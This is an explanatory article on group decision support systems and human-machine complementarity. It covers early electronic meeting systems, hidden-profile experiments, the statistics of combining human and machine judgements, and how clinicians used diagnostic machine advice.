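# Human-machine complementarity in group decision support: when people and machines together judge better than either alone

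## What are group decision support systems and human-machine complementarity?

A group decision support system (GDSS) is a computer system that helps several people frame, discuss and settle a decision together. Research on such systems grew out of work on computer aids for individual managers. A GDSS may or may not achieve human-machine complementarity, which means that the people and the machine together decide better than either would alone.

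Suppose a hiring panel of three people has one post to fill. Each member types at a laptop, and a screen at the front of the room shows the panel's anonymous comments on the candidates, its list of criteria and the tally of a first vote. The screen also shows a ranking of the candidates from an algorithm that the employer trained on records of earlier hires. The comments, criteria and tally are process support, which helps a group deliberate without recommending an answer. The ranking is machine advice, which is a recommendation, prediction or score that an algorithm gives to the people who decide, in this case the panel.

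### From single managers to groups

The older idea is the decision support system, which serves one decision maker. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) sorted managers' decisions by how much of the work a fixed procedure could do. They used the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of decision making: finding the problem, devising possible solutions and choosing one. Reordering stock under predictable demand is fully structured, because a rule handles every phase. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order. When all three phases are unstructured, a computer can do little beyond supplying data and displaying it usefully. Gorry and Morton expected interactive systems to help most with decisions in between, where a rule covers some phases and a person must handle the others.

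A decade later, Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems*, defined a decision support system as a computer-based aid for situations where full automation is impossible or undesirable. The second condition is more relevant to the hiring panel, because the employer could appoint whoever tops the algorithm's ranking. Keeping the panel is therefore a choice, and it is fair to ask whether the panel improves on the ranking it receives.

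Kraemer and King (1988), in *Computer-Based Systems for Cooperative Work and Group Decision Making*, complained that the literature seldom defined a group decision support system (GDSS). They started from a 1985 definition by the information systems researchers Gerardine DeSanctis and Brent Gallupe, who described an interactive computer system that helps a set of decision makers, working as a group, to solve unstructured problems. Besides the software, Kraemer and King included the room and its equipment, the group's procedures, and the people, often including a facilitator who runs the technology and sometimes the whole meeting. The results of a GDSS trial may therefore also reflect the facilitator's skill. DSS News' *GDSS* (2001) excluded e-mail and general groupware, on the grounds that a GDSS needs tools made specifically for joint decisions.

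*A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems* (DeSanctis and Gallupe, 1987) divides these systems into three levels by how much they intervene in the decision process. *The State of Group Support System Research Through a Survey of Papers* (Rausch, 1991) tabulates the features of each level.

Level 1 systems remove barriers to communication with features such as anonymous input, a common screen and automatic vote counts. One example is version 1.0 of SAMM (Software Aided Meeting Management), a University of Minnesota system that offered rating, ranking and voting within a standard sequence of problem-solving steps (*Conflict management and group decision support systems*, 1988). *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008) describes the room that housed it, which had a terminal for each member around a horseshoe-shaped table and a projector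 showing vote tallies and lists of ideas.

Level 2 systems add models and structured techniques that a group could not easily work through by hand. A panel might use a decision tree, a budget model, or an automated Delphi method, in which people give estimates separately and revise them after seeing a summary of everyone's answers.

Level 3 guides or controls the discussion. Proposed features included software that enforces Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of parliamentary procedure, and an automated "counselor" that advises a group on which rules to use. In 1991 Rausch knew of no system that combined all three levels.

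### Help with the discussion, or a view on the answer

A higher level does not bring more machine advice. The Level 3 counselor might suggest that the panel hear objections before voting, but it would not advise on whom to hire. At Level 2, suppose each panel member rates the candidates on five criteria, the panel agrees on weights, and the software calculates each candidate's weighted total. The resulting ranking looks much like the algorithm's, but it is process support because it only combines the members' own judgements. The algorithm's ranking draws on records of earlier hires, which the members did not supply.

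Process support and machine advice also address different failures. *Selection Criteria and Facilitation Training for the Study of Groupware* (Robichaux, 1993) describes problems caused by the meeting itself. Five people who share an hour have twelve minutes each to speak. While they wait, they forget their points or stop thinking of new ones, and a junior member may decide that contradicting the boss is unwise. Process support addresses these problems with simultaneous typing, anonymous entry and a stored record that everyone can consult. It does not help a panel whose members have said everything they know and still judge badly, but machine advice might.

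The distinction also determines what a researcher can measure. An algorithm that ranks candidates has an accuracy of its own, so the researcher can ask what would have happened had the employer followed it blindly. A shared screen that only supports the group's process has no accuracy to measure, so the natural comparison is between groups with the tool and similar groups without it. Such comparisons of the early systems produced mixed results. If a trial introduces the shared screen and the ranking together and compares the outcome only with an unaided panel, researchers cannot tell which one made the difference.

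### Better than the people, or better than both

A full test of a system that gives machine advice measures the accuracy of the humans alone (H), the machine alone (M) and the combination (C) on comparable cases. The system achieves augmentation if C is greater than H, and complementarity if C is greater than both H and M. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call complementarity "synergy" and liken it to "strong synergy" in human groups, where a group outperforms its best member.

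An experiment on individuals, not groups, illustrates the difference. Each participant saw a case and an algorithm's prediction, and sometimes also a description of how accurate the algorithm was on cases of that type. The design, the interface and the algorithm's accuracy stayed the same across tasks.

| Task | Humans alone (H) | Machine alone (M) | Combination (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
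| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Complementarity |

On the hotel reviews, the algorithm raised human accuracy by 14 points, which would look like a success in a study that didn't also test the algorithm alone. But the algorithm would have caught more fakes without human involvement. On the birds, the human-machine combination beat the better of the two alone by 9 points. Two tasks are not enough to establish which conditions lead to complementarity.

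Augmentation is still useful where the law requires a human decision or people object to an automated one on ethical grounds. The machine can't decide alone in those settings, so what matters is whether people decide better with its help. But Vaccaro and colleagues are right that most people who praise human-machine teams are making a stronger claim, that the team judges better than either the human or the machine alone, since otherwise they would use whichever of the two is better.

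In the hotel result, the combination differs from the machine alone only on cases where a participant departed from the advice. Some departures corrected a wrong answer and others spoiled a right one, so a shortfall of 4 points means that participants spoiled about four more answers than they corrected for every 100 reviews. Rejecting machine advice when it is right is called under-reliance, and following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance. A hiring panel under-relies on the algorithm when it passes over a strong candidate whom the algorithm correctly ranked first, and over-relies on it when it appoints a weak candidate because of the ranking. The same panel can make both errors, so a general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, reduces one error but increases the other.

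### Which humans, alone?

"Humans alone" is clear enough when there is one person and one machine. For a group, it could mean the average member, the best member, a majority vote or the verdict the group reaches after discussion, and these can differ widely.

Suppose the three panel members each judge whether each of many past applicants would succeed in the job. One member is right 80% of the time and the other two 65% each, for an average of 70%. If they make their errors independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time: all three members are right in about 34% of cases (0.80 × 0.65 × 0.65), and exactly two are right in about 45%. If the two weaker members instead go wrong on exactly the same applicants, they always vote together and decide the majority, so its accuracy drops to 65%. Error correlation is the degree to which judges go wrong on the same cases and in the same direction.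 Here it lowers the majority's accuracy by 14 points, even though each member's individual accuracy is unchanged.

Let the algorithm alone score 72%, and the panel with the algorithm 75%.

| Meaning of "humans alone" | H | Result when M = 72% and C = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 70% | Complementarity |
| Best member | 80% | Neither augmentation nor complementarity |
| Majority vote, independent errors | 79% | Neither augmentation nor complementarity |
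| Majority vote, weaker two always err together | 65% | Complementarity |
| Verdict after discussion | Known only from real meetings | Depends on the meetings |

A researcher could therefore report the same 75% as a success or a failure, depending on the standard. The average member is the easiest of these standards to defend for experiments on individuals, who work alone. It is too lenient for a panel, because no employer with three interviewers would pick one at random and ignore the other two. The best member is a demanding standard, but the panel usually does not know in advance who that is, and a researcher who picks the top scorer afterwards partly rewards luck. A majority vote takes little effort, so a system that cannot beat it needs some other justification.

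The verdict after discussion is the strongest candidate for the main baseline, because it is what the panel would have produced without the system. It is also the hardest to obtain, since it cannot be calculated from the members' individual judgments. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an experiment on four-person groups. When participants had full information, 67% of them preferred the best-supported option before discussion, and 83% of their groups chose it. In another condition, where the information was distributed differently among the members, the figures were 25% and 24%, so discussion did not help.

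### The hidden profile

The task behind those figures, called a hidden profile, is now a standard tool for studying group decisions. Members can identify the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds privately. Stasser and Titus set out a three-person version on paper, which translates easily to the hiring panel. Seven facts favour candidate A and four favour candidate B, all equally weighty. All three members know the four facts favouring B and one of the facts favouring A. The other six facts favouring A are divided among them, two to each member.

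| Panel member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Second | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Third | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Panel, after pooling everything | 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

Each member reasons correctly from the facts they have but reaches the wrong conclusion, so even the best member is wrong and the group votes unanimously for B. The group can find A only by sharing those facts in discussion, which makes the hidden profile a clean test of whether meetings help people combine what they know.

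Stasser and Titus suspected that it often would not, for two reasons. First, a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, then a fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Second, people tend to recall and argue for facts that support the choice they already favour. Both effects push the panel towards B.

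Students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight favourable facts, and each rival had four. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the researchers divided A's favourable facts among the members, two each, only 18% of 38 groups chose A, even though the instructions had warned everyone that colleagues might hold different information. Across all conditions, 47 groups had one candidate ahead in members' private preferences before discussion, and 43 of them chose that candidate. For this kind of task, then, discussion often did little to change a group's initial preference.

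"Best" in this design means only best supported by the pooled facts, as Stasser and Titus point out; nobody can check who would have made the better president. In a later study, *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) gave three-person groups a question with a definite answer, asking which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members talked more about the facts they shared, but decision quality depended only on how many unshared facts they discussed.

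Disagreement at the start is one possible remedy, but studies have found different results. Stasser and Titus split their groups' initial support between the two weaker candidates, expecting the conflict to draw out more information, and saw no benefit. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a personnel selection case with four candidates and found that dissent before the discussion improved decisions.

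A GDSS could respond to a hidden profile by displaying every member's facts, which addresses the cause directly, or by having an algorithm rank the options. The effect of the ranking depends on the algorithm's data. With all eleven facts, the algorithm can rank A first even when no member would. But if it has only the five facts that every member already knows, it will rank B first, and an apparently independent source will confirm the panel's mistake.

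## Did the first group decision support systems improve decisions?

The systems of the 1980s and 1990s could already put every member's facts on a common screen. They reliably helped groups produce more ideas, but on average they did not measurably improve decisions. They improved decisions under some conditions and made them worse under others. Later researchers often called much the same software "group support systems".

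### A session in an electronic meeting room

The best-known system came from the University of Arizona, whose meeting rooms had been running since 1985, according to *Information technology to support electronic meetings* by Dennis, George and colleagues. Its software was called PLEXSYS and later GroupSystems. Rausch describes a large Arizona room with tiered seats, shared terminals and two projection screens.

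At a NASA workshop whose papers Noor and Malone (1999) collected in *Advanced Group Support Systems and Facilities*, Floyd Lewis, a professor of information systems, described the facilitator's job. Before the meeting, the facilitator met the person who wanted it and settled its purpose, then drew up an agenda and chose a software tool for each step, sometimes with help from a technician called the "chauffeur". During the meeting, the facilitator led the spoken discussion of the lists or graphs on the screen. The group might switch between typing and talking several times in a session.

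*The Effects of Interaction Frequency on the Productivity and Satisfaction* (Connolly and Jessup, 1993) uses the example question of what to do about campus parking. In Arizona's Electronic Brainstorming tool, each member saw the question on a terminal, typed a suggestion of up to five lines and sent it off. The software immediately replaced it with another file containing the same question and someone else's suggestion. The member added a comment, sent that file on and received another at random. By the end, each file held a loose chain of ideas from several people.

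Other tools narrowed the ideas down. Robert Briggs, who managed products for the company that sold GroupSystems, described them at the NASA workshop. The group used the Categorizer to pick out the key issues from the comments. The Topic Commenter gave each issue an electronic card that everyone could read and anyone could write on at any time. Polling tools then showed where members agreed and disagreed, and the group left with a searchable transcript.

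Minnesota's SAMM served smaller groups, of three to sixteen people, who could run its menus themselves or ask a facilitator or technician for help. In one of the Minnesota team's standard exercises, members acted as a foundation's board and divided money among six projects, such as helping the homeless or improving the town library. Hiltz, Dufner and colleagues rebuilt SAMM's main tools for their own experiments and described how the tools worked in *Distributed Group Support Systems* (1996). Members typed alternatives into a common list and revised it. They could then vote for one item, vote yes or no on each, or give each a rating or weight.

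In both systems, the machine carried and stored messages, counted votes and computed weighted totals. People supplied all the judgement, including the ideas, the criteria, the ratings and the interpretation of the results. Briggs acknowledged this limit, advising people to ask an expert if a single expert had the answer, because GroupSystems would not help.

### Process gains and process losses

In *Electronic Meeting Systems To Support Group Work*, Nunamaker, Dennis and colleagues (1991) analysed meetings in terms of process gains and process losses. These are the ways that working together makes a group produce more or less than its members would separately. For example, there is a process gain when one person's remark prompts another's idea. On this view, a GDSS helps if the gains it adds and the losses it removes outweigh the new losses it creates.

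Psychologists already knew that people who brainstorm aloud produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Connolly and Jessup take three possible reasons from a 1987 study by Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe. People may lose ideas while waiting for a turn, they may fear judgement, or they may make less effort when they see little connection between their own work and the group's output. The first two are the meeting problems that Robichaux described. Diehl and Stroebe concluded that waiting reduced the number of ideas the most.

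When group members type at the same time, nobody has to wait for a turn, but everyone has more to read. In a group of twelve whose members type equal amounts, each person writes one-twelfth of the text and has to read the rest.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brainstorming Electronically* points out that anonymity lowers the fear of judgement, which can be especially strong when an idea implies criticism of current practice. But anonymity also prevents readers from weighing a comment by its source. A warning about the budget deserves more attention if it comes from the accountant than if it comes from someone guessing, and anonymous entry hides which of them wrote it. Anonymity may also make slacking and misbehaviour easier. Connolly and Jessup had to drop one three-person group whose comments were anonymous from their analysis. One member began typing silly remarks, a second joined in, and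 the third pleaded with them to return to the task, then gave up and joined them.

With a written record, people have less to remember, but replies arrive late, and people may be less likely to notice a comment in a long file than one made aloud.

### More ideas, at least in large groups

If waiting to speak is the main problem, electronic brainstorming should help large groups most, because each extra speaker makes the wait longer. Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992), in *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size*, tested this on 120 students at Queen's University in Ontario, in groups of two, four and six, and on 144 students at Arizona, in groups of six and twelve. Every group brainstormed both aloud and by computer, in varying order. In both experiments, the larger groups produced more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas by computer than aloud, and their members were more satisfied.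 The two methods differed less for the smaller groups.

Doing better than a spoken meeting is not much of an achievement, however, if people do better still by working alone and pooling their lists. Researchers call people who work this way a nominal group. Connolly and Jessup gave students 40 minutes on the parking problem and counted their original ideas.

| Arrangement | Average number of original ideas |
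|---|---|
| One person alone | 8.4 |
| Nominal group of three | 24.4 |
| Three people exchanging files every ten minutes | 16.7 |
| Three people exchanging files every two minutes | 29.6 |

Connolly and Jessup expected the ten-minute rhythm to work best because it left time to think between exchanges, but it did worse than simple pooling. The two-minute groups did better than the nominal groups, though the difference was not statistically significant, and members of the two-minute groups felt hurried and interrupted.

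The nominal figure is probably too high. It is nearly three times the solo figure, which suggests that ideas two people had thought of separately were counted twice. It is also based on only twelve people, whom the researchers recombined into thirty groups.

Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, concluded that electronic brainstorming gave large groups a clear benefit over nominal groups, but that any benefit for small groups was an illusion. A reply in the same journal, *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, argued that the evidence did not establish an advantage even for groups of nine or more. The dispute hardly matters for a hiring panel of three, because neither paper claimed a benefit at that size.

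### Did more ideas lead to better decisions?

Two reviews, nine years apart, reached different conclusions. In *The effects of electronic meetings on group processes and outcomes*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1990) examined 28 studies. They separated systems that structure the decision, for example with a decision tree, from systems that mainly support communication. Alan Dennis, one of the Arizona researchers, presented the later review at the NASA workshop. It was a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, and included only studies that compared groups with and without a system.

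| Review | Decision quality | Time taken | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsonneault and Kraemer, decision-structuring systems | Higher in most studies | Shorter in six of eight studies | Higher in eight of nine studies |
| Pinsonneault and Kraemer, communication systems | Higher in most studies | Longer in every study | Inconsistent |
| Dennis, all systems | No significant difference | Longer | No significant difference |

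Dennis found that groups using a GDSS gained 0.78 standard deviations in the number or quality of their ideas. If scores follow a bell curve, the average group with a GDSS did better than about 78% of groups without one. Groups with a GDSS did not, on average, make better decisions.

The two reviews probably differ because they counted different kinds of study. Pinsonneault and Kraemer tallied the direction of each finding, and they warned that many of the favorable findings about time and satisfaction came from studies without control groups. Many participants had volunteered to try a computer system, and such volunteers tend to like computers. Few studies separated the software's effect from the facilitator's, or from the effect of following any orderly procedure.

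DeSanctis and colleagues at Minnesota isolated the effect of procedure by comparing groups without help, groups that followed SAMM's procedures manually and groups that used SAMM. Both the manual procedures and the software brought members closer to agreement than no help did, so part of the benefit came from having a procedure. The software worked better than the manual procedures when members strongly disagreed at the start. It also led to better solutions on a complex task with a measurable standard of quality, but not reliably on a simple one.

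In two laboratory experiments, members who used the system rated their decisions lower and were less satisfied with the process than members who used the manual procedures. They spent much of the meeting working out how to operate the system. They also argued more openly, probably because the displayed ratings exposed their differences. In *Adoption Patterns and Attitudinal Development in Computer-Supported Meetings*, Zigurs, DeSanctis and Billingsley (1991) followed eight groups through eight two-hour sessions with SAMM over two months. Three groups adopted it, four greatly reduced their use after the third or fourth meeting, and one rejected it from the start.

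Dennis's average also combines opposite effects. With a GDSS, groups that met in one room made better decisions than groups without one, while groups whose members worked in different places or at different times made worse ones. Decisions also improved when members both talked and typed before an electronic vote, or when a facilitator helped a group that was new to the software or the task. Small groups took longer with a GDSS and liked it less, whereas large groups took no longer and liked it more. Each of these comparisons splits the same pool of studies into smaller sets, so the results are less certain than the overall one.

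### Sharing facts without using them

The hidden profile task, in which group members must pool private facts to find the best option, is a more direct test because it shows whether a group fails for lack of information or for some other reason. *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making* (Dennis, 1996) used such a task to compare groups that talked with groups that used a GDSS.

The talking groups exchanged only a small portion of what they knew and chose badly. The GDSS groups exchanged about 50% more, enough for every group to identify the best option, but only one group chose it.

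So the software largely removed the obstacle that Stasser and Titus had suspected, that privately held facts never come up, and the decisions were still poor. Dennis suggested four possible explanations:

- Members could not fit the new information into what they already knew.
- The way they used the software got in the way of thinking.
- Anonymity and delayed feedback made the new information less credible, so members chose not to think it through.
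- Typed information stood out less than spoken information.

Comparing talk with a GDSS cannot separate these, since typing, anonymity and delay all came as one package.

The software displayed facts but left members to weigh them. If the three members of the hiring panel in the hidden profile example type in all eleven facts, seven for candidate A and four for candidate B, each member has four new facts to read, all in A's favour. Each must still notice that the facts favour A and give up a preference for B that had seemed well founded. If they vote without doing so, the software will report three votes for B. Discussing unshared facts helped the groups that Winquist and Larson studied, and that takes more than posting them.

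How opinion is divided within a group seems to affect whether the group uses what it reads. Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor (1997), in *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making*, compared groups that were split into a majority and a minority with groups that had no majority preference. A GDSS increased the exchange of information in both. The split groups also made better decisions with it, in no more time, because it helped the minority overcome the group's drift towards the majority's choice. The groups with no majority preference made worse decisions with the GDSS than without it, despite exchanging more information.

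### Why companies reported better results than laboratories

Organisations that used the systems reported better results. In Noor and Malone, Briggs describes thirty teams that solved production problems at IBM's plant in Owego, New York. With GroupSystems, they used half as much labour on average and cut the calendar time of their projects by 90%. Six more IBM sites did slightly better the following year. On the US Navy command ship Coronado, a planning staff prepared courses of action for the admiral in 30 minutes instead of 90 and considered several times as many options.

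Briggs worked for the vendor, and IBM compared its results with its own historical records rather than with teams working without the software over the same period. His team had also helped to design a new procedure in each place, so the savings can't be attributed to the software alone. The figures measure speed and volume, so they don't show whether a staff that drafted more options in less time also picked a better one.

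Some of the gap may still be real. In *A Comparison of Laboratory and Field Research*, Dennis, Nunamaker and Vogel (1990) identified 24 potentially important differences in organisations, groups, tasks and equipment, and argued that the two kinds of research had studied different situations. Task length is an obvious difference, since most of the experiments in Dennis's meta-analysis used tasks of half a day or less, which leaves little time for the benefits of a new system to outweigh the effort of learning it. He had also studied 18 Defense Department task forces whose projects took five days or more, where a GDSS cut the time required by 75%. But when he followed six hospital project teams for seven weeks, those with a GDSS spent more time in meetings than the others and produced better work.

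The lack of control groups may explain as much of the gap between field and laboratory results as the setting does. In Dennis's meta-analysis, where every study had a comparison group, field and laboratory results did not differ significantly. But the analysis included very few field studies, so it could have missed a real difference.

### What became of the meeting rooms

A dedicated room needed terminals, projectors, special software and usually someone trained to run it. In 1991, Rausch attributed the slow commercial uptake to large start-up costs and uncertain results. Regular use was also hard to sustain. Briggs found that teams kept using GroupSystems when they had a procedure to repeat, but tended to give it up when they used it only for one-off problems. *Group Support Systems (GSS)*, which describes a groupware project that began in 1992, reports that trained facilitators did not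 automatically take to the new tools.

Once personal computers were networked, groups no longer needed the room for most of its functions. By 1999 Briggs's company planned to sell GroupSystems over the web by the minute, day, month or year, and to let other programs embed its shared lists and outlines. Lewis's system, MeetingWorks, already let absent members contribute and vote through a browser. Ordinary office software now does much of this. Several people can edit one document at once, video-meeting programs run polls and collect anonymous questions, and online whiteboards let a group sort its notes into categories. But few meetings have a facilitator who plans which tool to use at each step and leads the discussion between steps.

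People now also use these tools when group members are in different places, the setting where the early evidence was weakest. Hiltz and colleagues gave 31 dispersed groups five working days for the foundation exercise. Groups with the list and voting tools thought more highly of the discussion than groups without them, but came no closer to agreement. Dennis advised collecting ideas over the web and meeting in person for a critical decision. Hiltz's groups communicated only through typed messages, so a panel on a video call, whose members can interrupt and question one another, may do better than those results suggest.

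## What must be true for a combination to beat both the human and the machine?

In the early systems, people supplied every judgement. A machine that makes its own estimates can improve a group's decisions in two ways. Its errors may partly cancel the people's, or someone may be able to tell whether to trust the people or the machine in a particular case. Both require the people and the machine to make different errors. The second also requires someone to know which cases each tends to get wrong.

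### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the employer wants to predict each new hire's performance score after a year, on a scale from 0 to 100. A human and a machine each make an estimate. Both are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many hires. The better judge's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the worse judge's have rσ, so r = 2 means errors twice as large. The correlation between their errors is ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1.

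The error variance of the simple average is a quarter of the sum of both variances and twice the covariance:

(σ² + r²σ² + 2ρrσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + r² + 2ρr) / 4

The average beats the better judge only if its error variance is below σ², which requires r² + 2ρr to be below 3. For two equally good judges (r = 1), that holds whenever ρ is below 1, so averaging helps unless their errors are identical. But if r = 2 and ρ = 0, the left side is 4, and the average is less accurate than the better judge. For example, if the machine's standard error is 10 points and the human's is 20, the average has a standard error of 11.2 points.

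Unequal weights solve this. With a weight of 0.8 on the machine and 0.2 on the human, the variance is 0.64σ² + 0.04 × 4σ² = 0.8σ², which gives a standard error of 8.9 points. In general, the best weight for the worse judge is (1 − ρr) / (1 + r² − 2ρr), which is positive only when ρ is below 1/r.

| Worse judge's standard error ÷ better judge's | Equal weights help if ρ is below | The worse judge deserves some weight if ρ is below |
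|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

When the correlation is above the limit in the last column, the best formula gives the worse judge a negative weight, which moves the combined estimate away from that judge's. Few employers would know the correlation well enough to try this. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) derives the best weight for a given set of cases and explains it as a correction to the machine's estimate. The human's estimate is useful if it tends to differ from the machine's in the direction of the truth.

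A weighted average of the human's and the machine's judgments cannot remove an error that both make every time. If both rate every applicant five points too high, the average will also be five points too high, whatever the weights.

### Adding a machine to a group

Now let n people make separate estimates, each with error variance σ² and with correlation c between any two members' errors. The variance of their average combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

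σ²[n + n(n − 1)c] / n² = σ²(c + (1 − c)/n)

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. Adding people averages out their individual errors but not the error they share. Adding a machine can reduce that shared error if the machine's errors differ from the people's. In the table below, every judge has a standard error of 20 points, the people's errors correlate at 0.5, and the machine's errors are unrelated to theirs.

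| Judges, equally weighted | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One person, or the machine | σ² | 20.0 |
| Three people | 0.67σ² | 16.3 |
| Four people | 0.63σ² | 15.8 |
| Unlimited people | 0.50σ² | 14.1 |
| Three people and the machine | 0.44σ² | 13.2 |

The machine is no more accurate than any one member, yet three people and the machine together are more accurate than any number of people alone. This advantage comes entirely from the machine making different errors from the people. If its errors also correlated with each person's at 0.5, adding it would help exactly as much as adding one more person. This could easily happen if the algorithm learned from earlier panels' ratings of applicants rather than from how the hires later performed.

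*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much human and machine errors differ in one task. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 images. A statistical model then estimated how strongly the underlying scores that two judges, human or machine, gave each category were correlated, after accounting for the right answer. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

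The same model combined the judges' answers in pairs. It used images with known answers to estimate how accurate and how correlated the judges were, then chose the most probable category for each new image. Nobody in the experiment saw a network's answer before giving their own, so the results show how well the model combines answers but don't show how well people would use a network's advice.

Steyvers and colleagues set a demanding benchmark, asking when a human–machine pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Let d be how far a judge's score for the right category stands out from the noise. Under their assumptions, which include normally distributed scores and interchangeable judges of each kind, a human–machine pair's squared strength is

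(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρd_Hd_M) / (1 − ρ²)

and that of two equal judges is 2d²/(1 + ρ). They drew their predicted zone of complementarity with correlations of 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between humans and 0.71 between machines. With those values, a machine weaker than the human needs a d of at least 79% of the human's for the mixed pair to win, and a human weaker than the machine needs at least 72% of the machine's. The mixed pair therefore wins only when the two are fairly close in ability, as Steyvers and colleagues also found in their data. Beating one human and one machine is easier. The ideal formula does that unless ρ exactly equals the weaker judge's d divided by the stronger's, the counterpart of the 1/r limit for averages.

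Language models may offer less variety than those networks did. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science questions and found their errors positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably eliminate it. Combining predictions can still improve accuracy when errors are positively correlated, as the first table shows, but the possible gain is smaller.

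### Settling yes-or-no disagreements

Averaging numerical estimates can cancel their errors. If the true score is 50 and the estimates are 40 and 60, the average is exactly right. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged this way, so if one judge says "hire" and the other says "reject", someone has to choose between them.

Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time and the human 70%, with independent errors. Both are right in 56% of cases (0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong in 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so they disagree in the remaining 38%. If the final decision follows the shared answer whenever they agree, its accuracy is 56% plus the percentage of all cases in which a disagreement is settled correctly. To pass 80%, the people settling the disagreements must get more than 24 of every 38 right, or just over 63%. Always siding with the machine gets exactly 24 of 38 right, which only matches the machine's 80%.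 Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 75% overall, which beats the human but not the machine.

The amount of overlap in their errors changes both the threshold and the most that the combination can achieve.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Disagreements to settle correctly to beat the machine | Accuracy if every disagreement goes the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | More than 60% | 100% |
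| 6% (independent errors) | 38% | More than 63% | 94% |
| 15% | 20% | More than 75% | 85% |
| 20% | 10% | Impossible | 80% |

In the last row, the human is wrong whenever the machine is wrong, so the human can't correct any of the machine's errors. Ferrario argues that, at least when the stakes are high, the benchmark should be the ceiling in the last column, which is a much stricter standard than complementarity. Ferrario also proves that a rule that always picks one of the two answers can never exceed this ceiling.

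A panel has more votes to combine. In the earlier example, the three members were right 80%, 65% and 65% of the time, and the algorithm was right 72% of the time. Suppose all four make independent errors, and the panel follows its best member unless the other two members and the algorithm all give the opposite answer. Overruling the best member corrects a mistake in 6.1% of cases and introduces one in 2.7%. The rule is therefore right about 83% of the time, more often than the best member, the majority or the algorithm. It works only if the panel knows who its best member is and the three opposing votes don't all reflect the same mistake.

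### What clinicians did with the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this bookkeeping into a test for real systems. They record whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight reliance patterns. The counts below come from radiologists who each gave a diagnosis from a knee scan, saw the machine's, and then gave a final one.

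| First answer | Machine | Final answer | What happened | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody caught the error | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Left a shared wrong answer | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer against good advice | 238 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a correction | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer for bad advice | 21 |
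| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer against bad advice | 202 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Left a shared right answer | 11 |
| Right | Right | Right | Everyone was right | 947 |

The combination beats the machine if there are more cases where only the final answer is right than cases where only the machine is right. When people never abandon an answer that the machine shares, this means that people who keep their own answer against the machine must be right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction. Their second condition, Algorithmic Correction, is that people who switch to the machine's answer must be right more often than wrong. It determines whether the combination beats the human. Together the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. If the machine is more accurate than the human, only Human Correction needs checking,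 because a combination that beats the machine also beats the human.

The radiologists failed the first test, by 202 to 238, but passed the second, by 46 to 21. The first test separates all seven clinical cases.

| Case | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Final | Kept own answer against the machine: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
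| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

The machine was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and slightly less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, so the team loses the benefit of people and machine making different errors.

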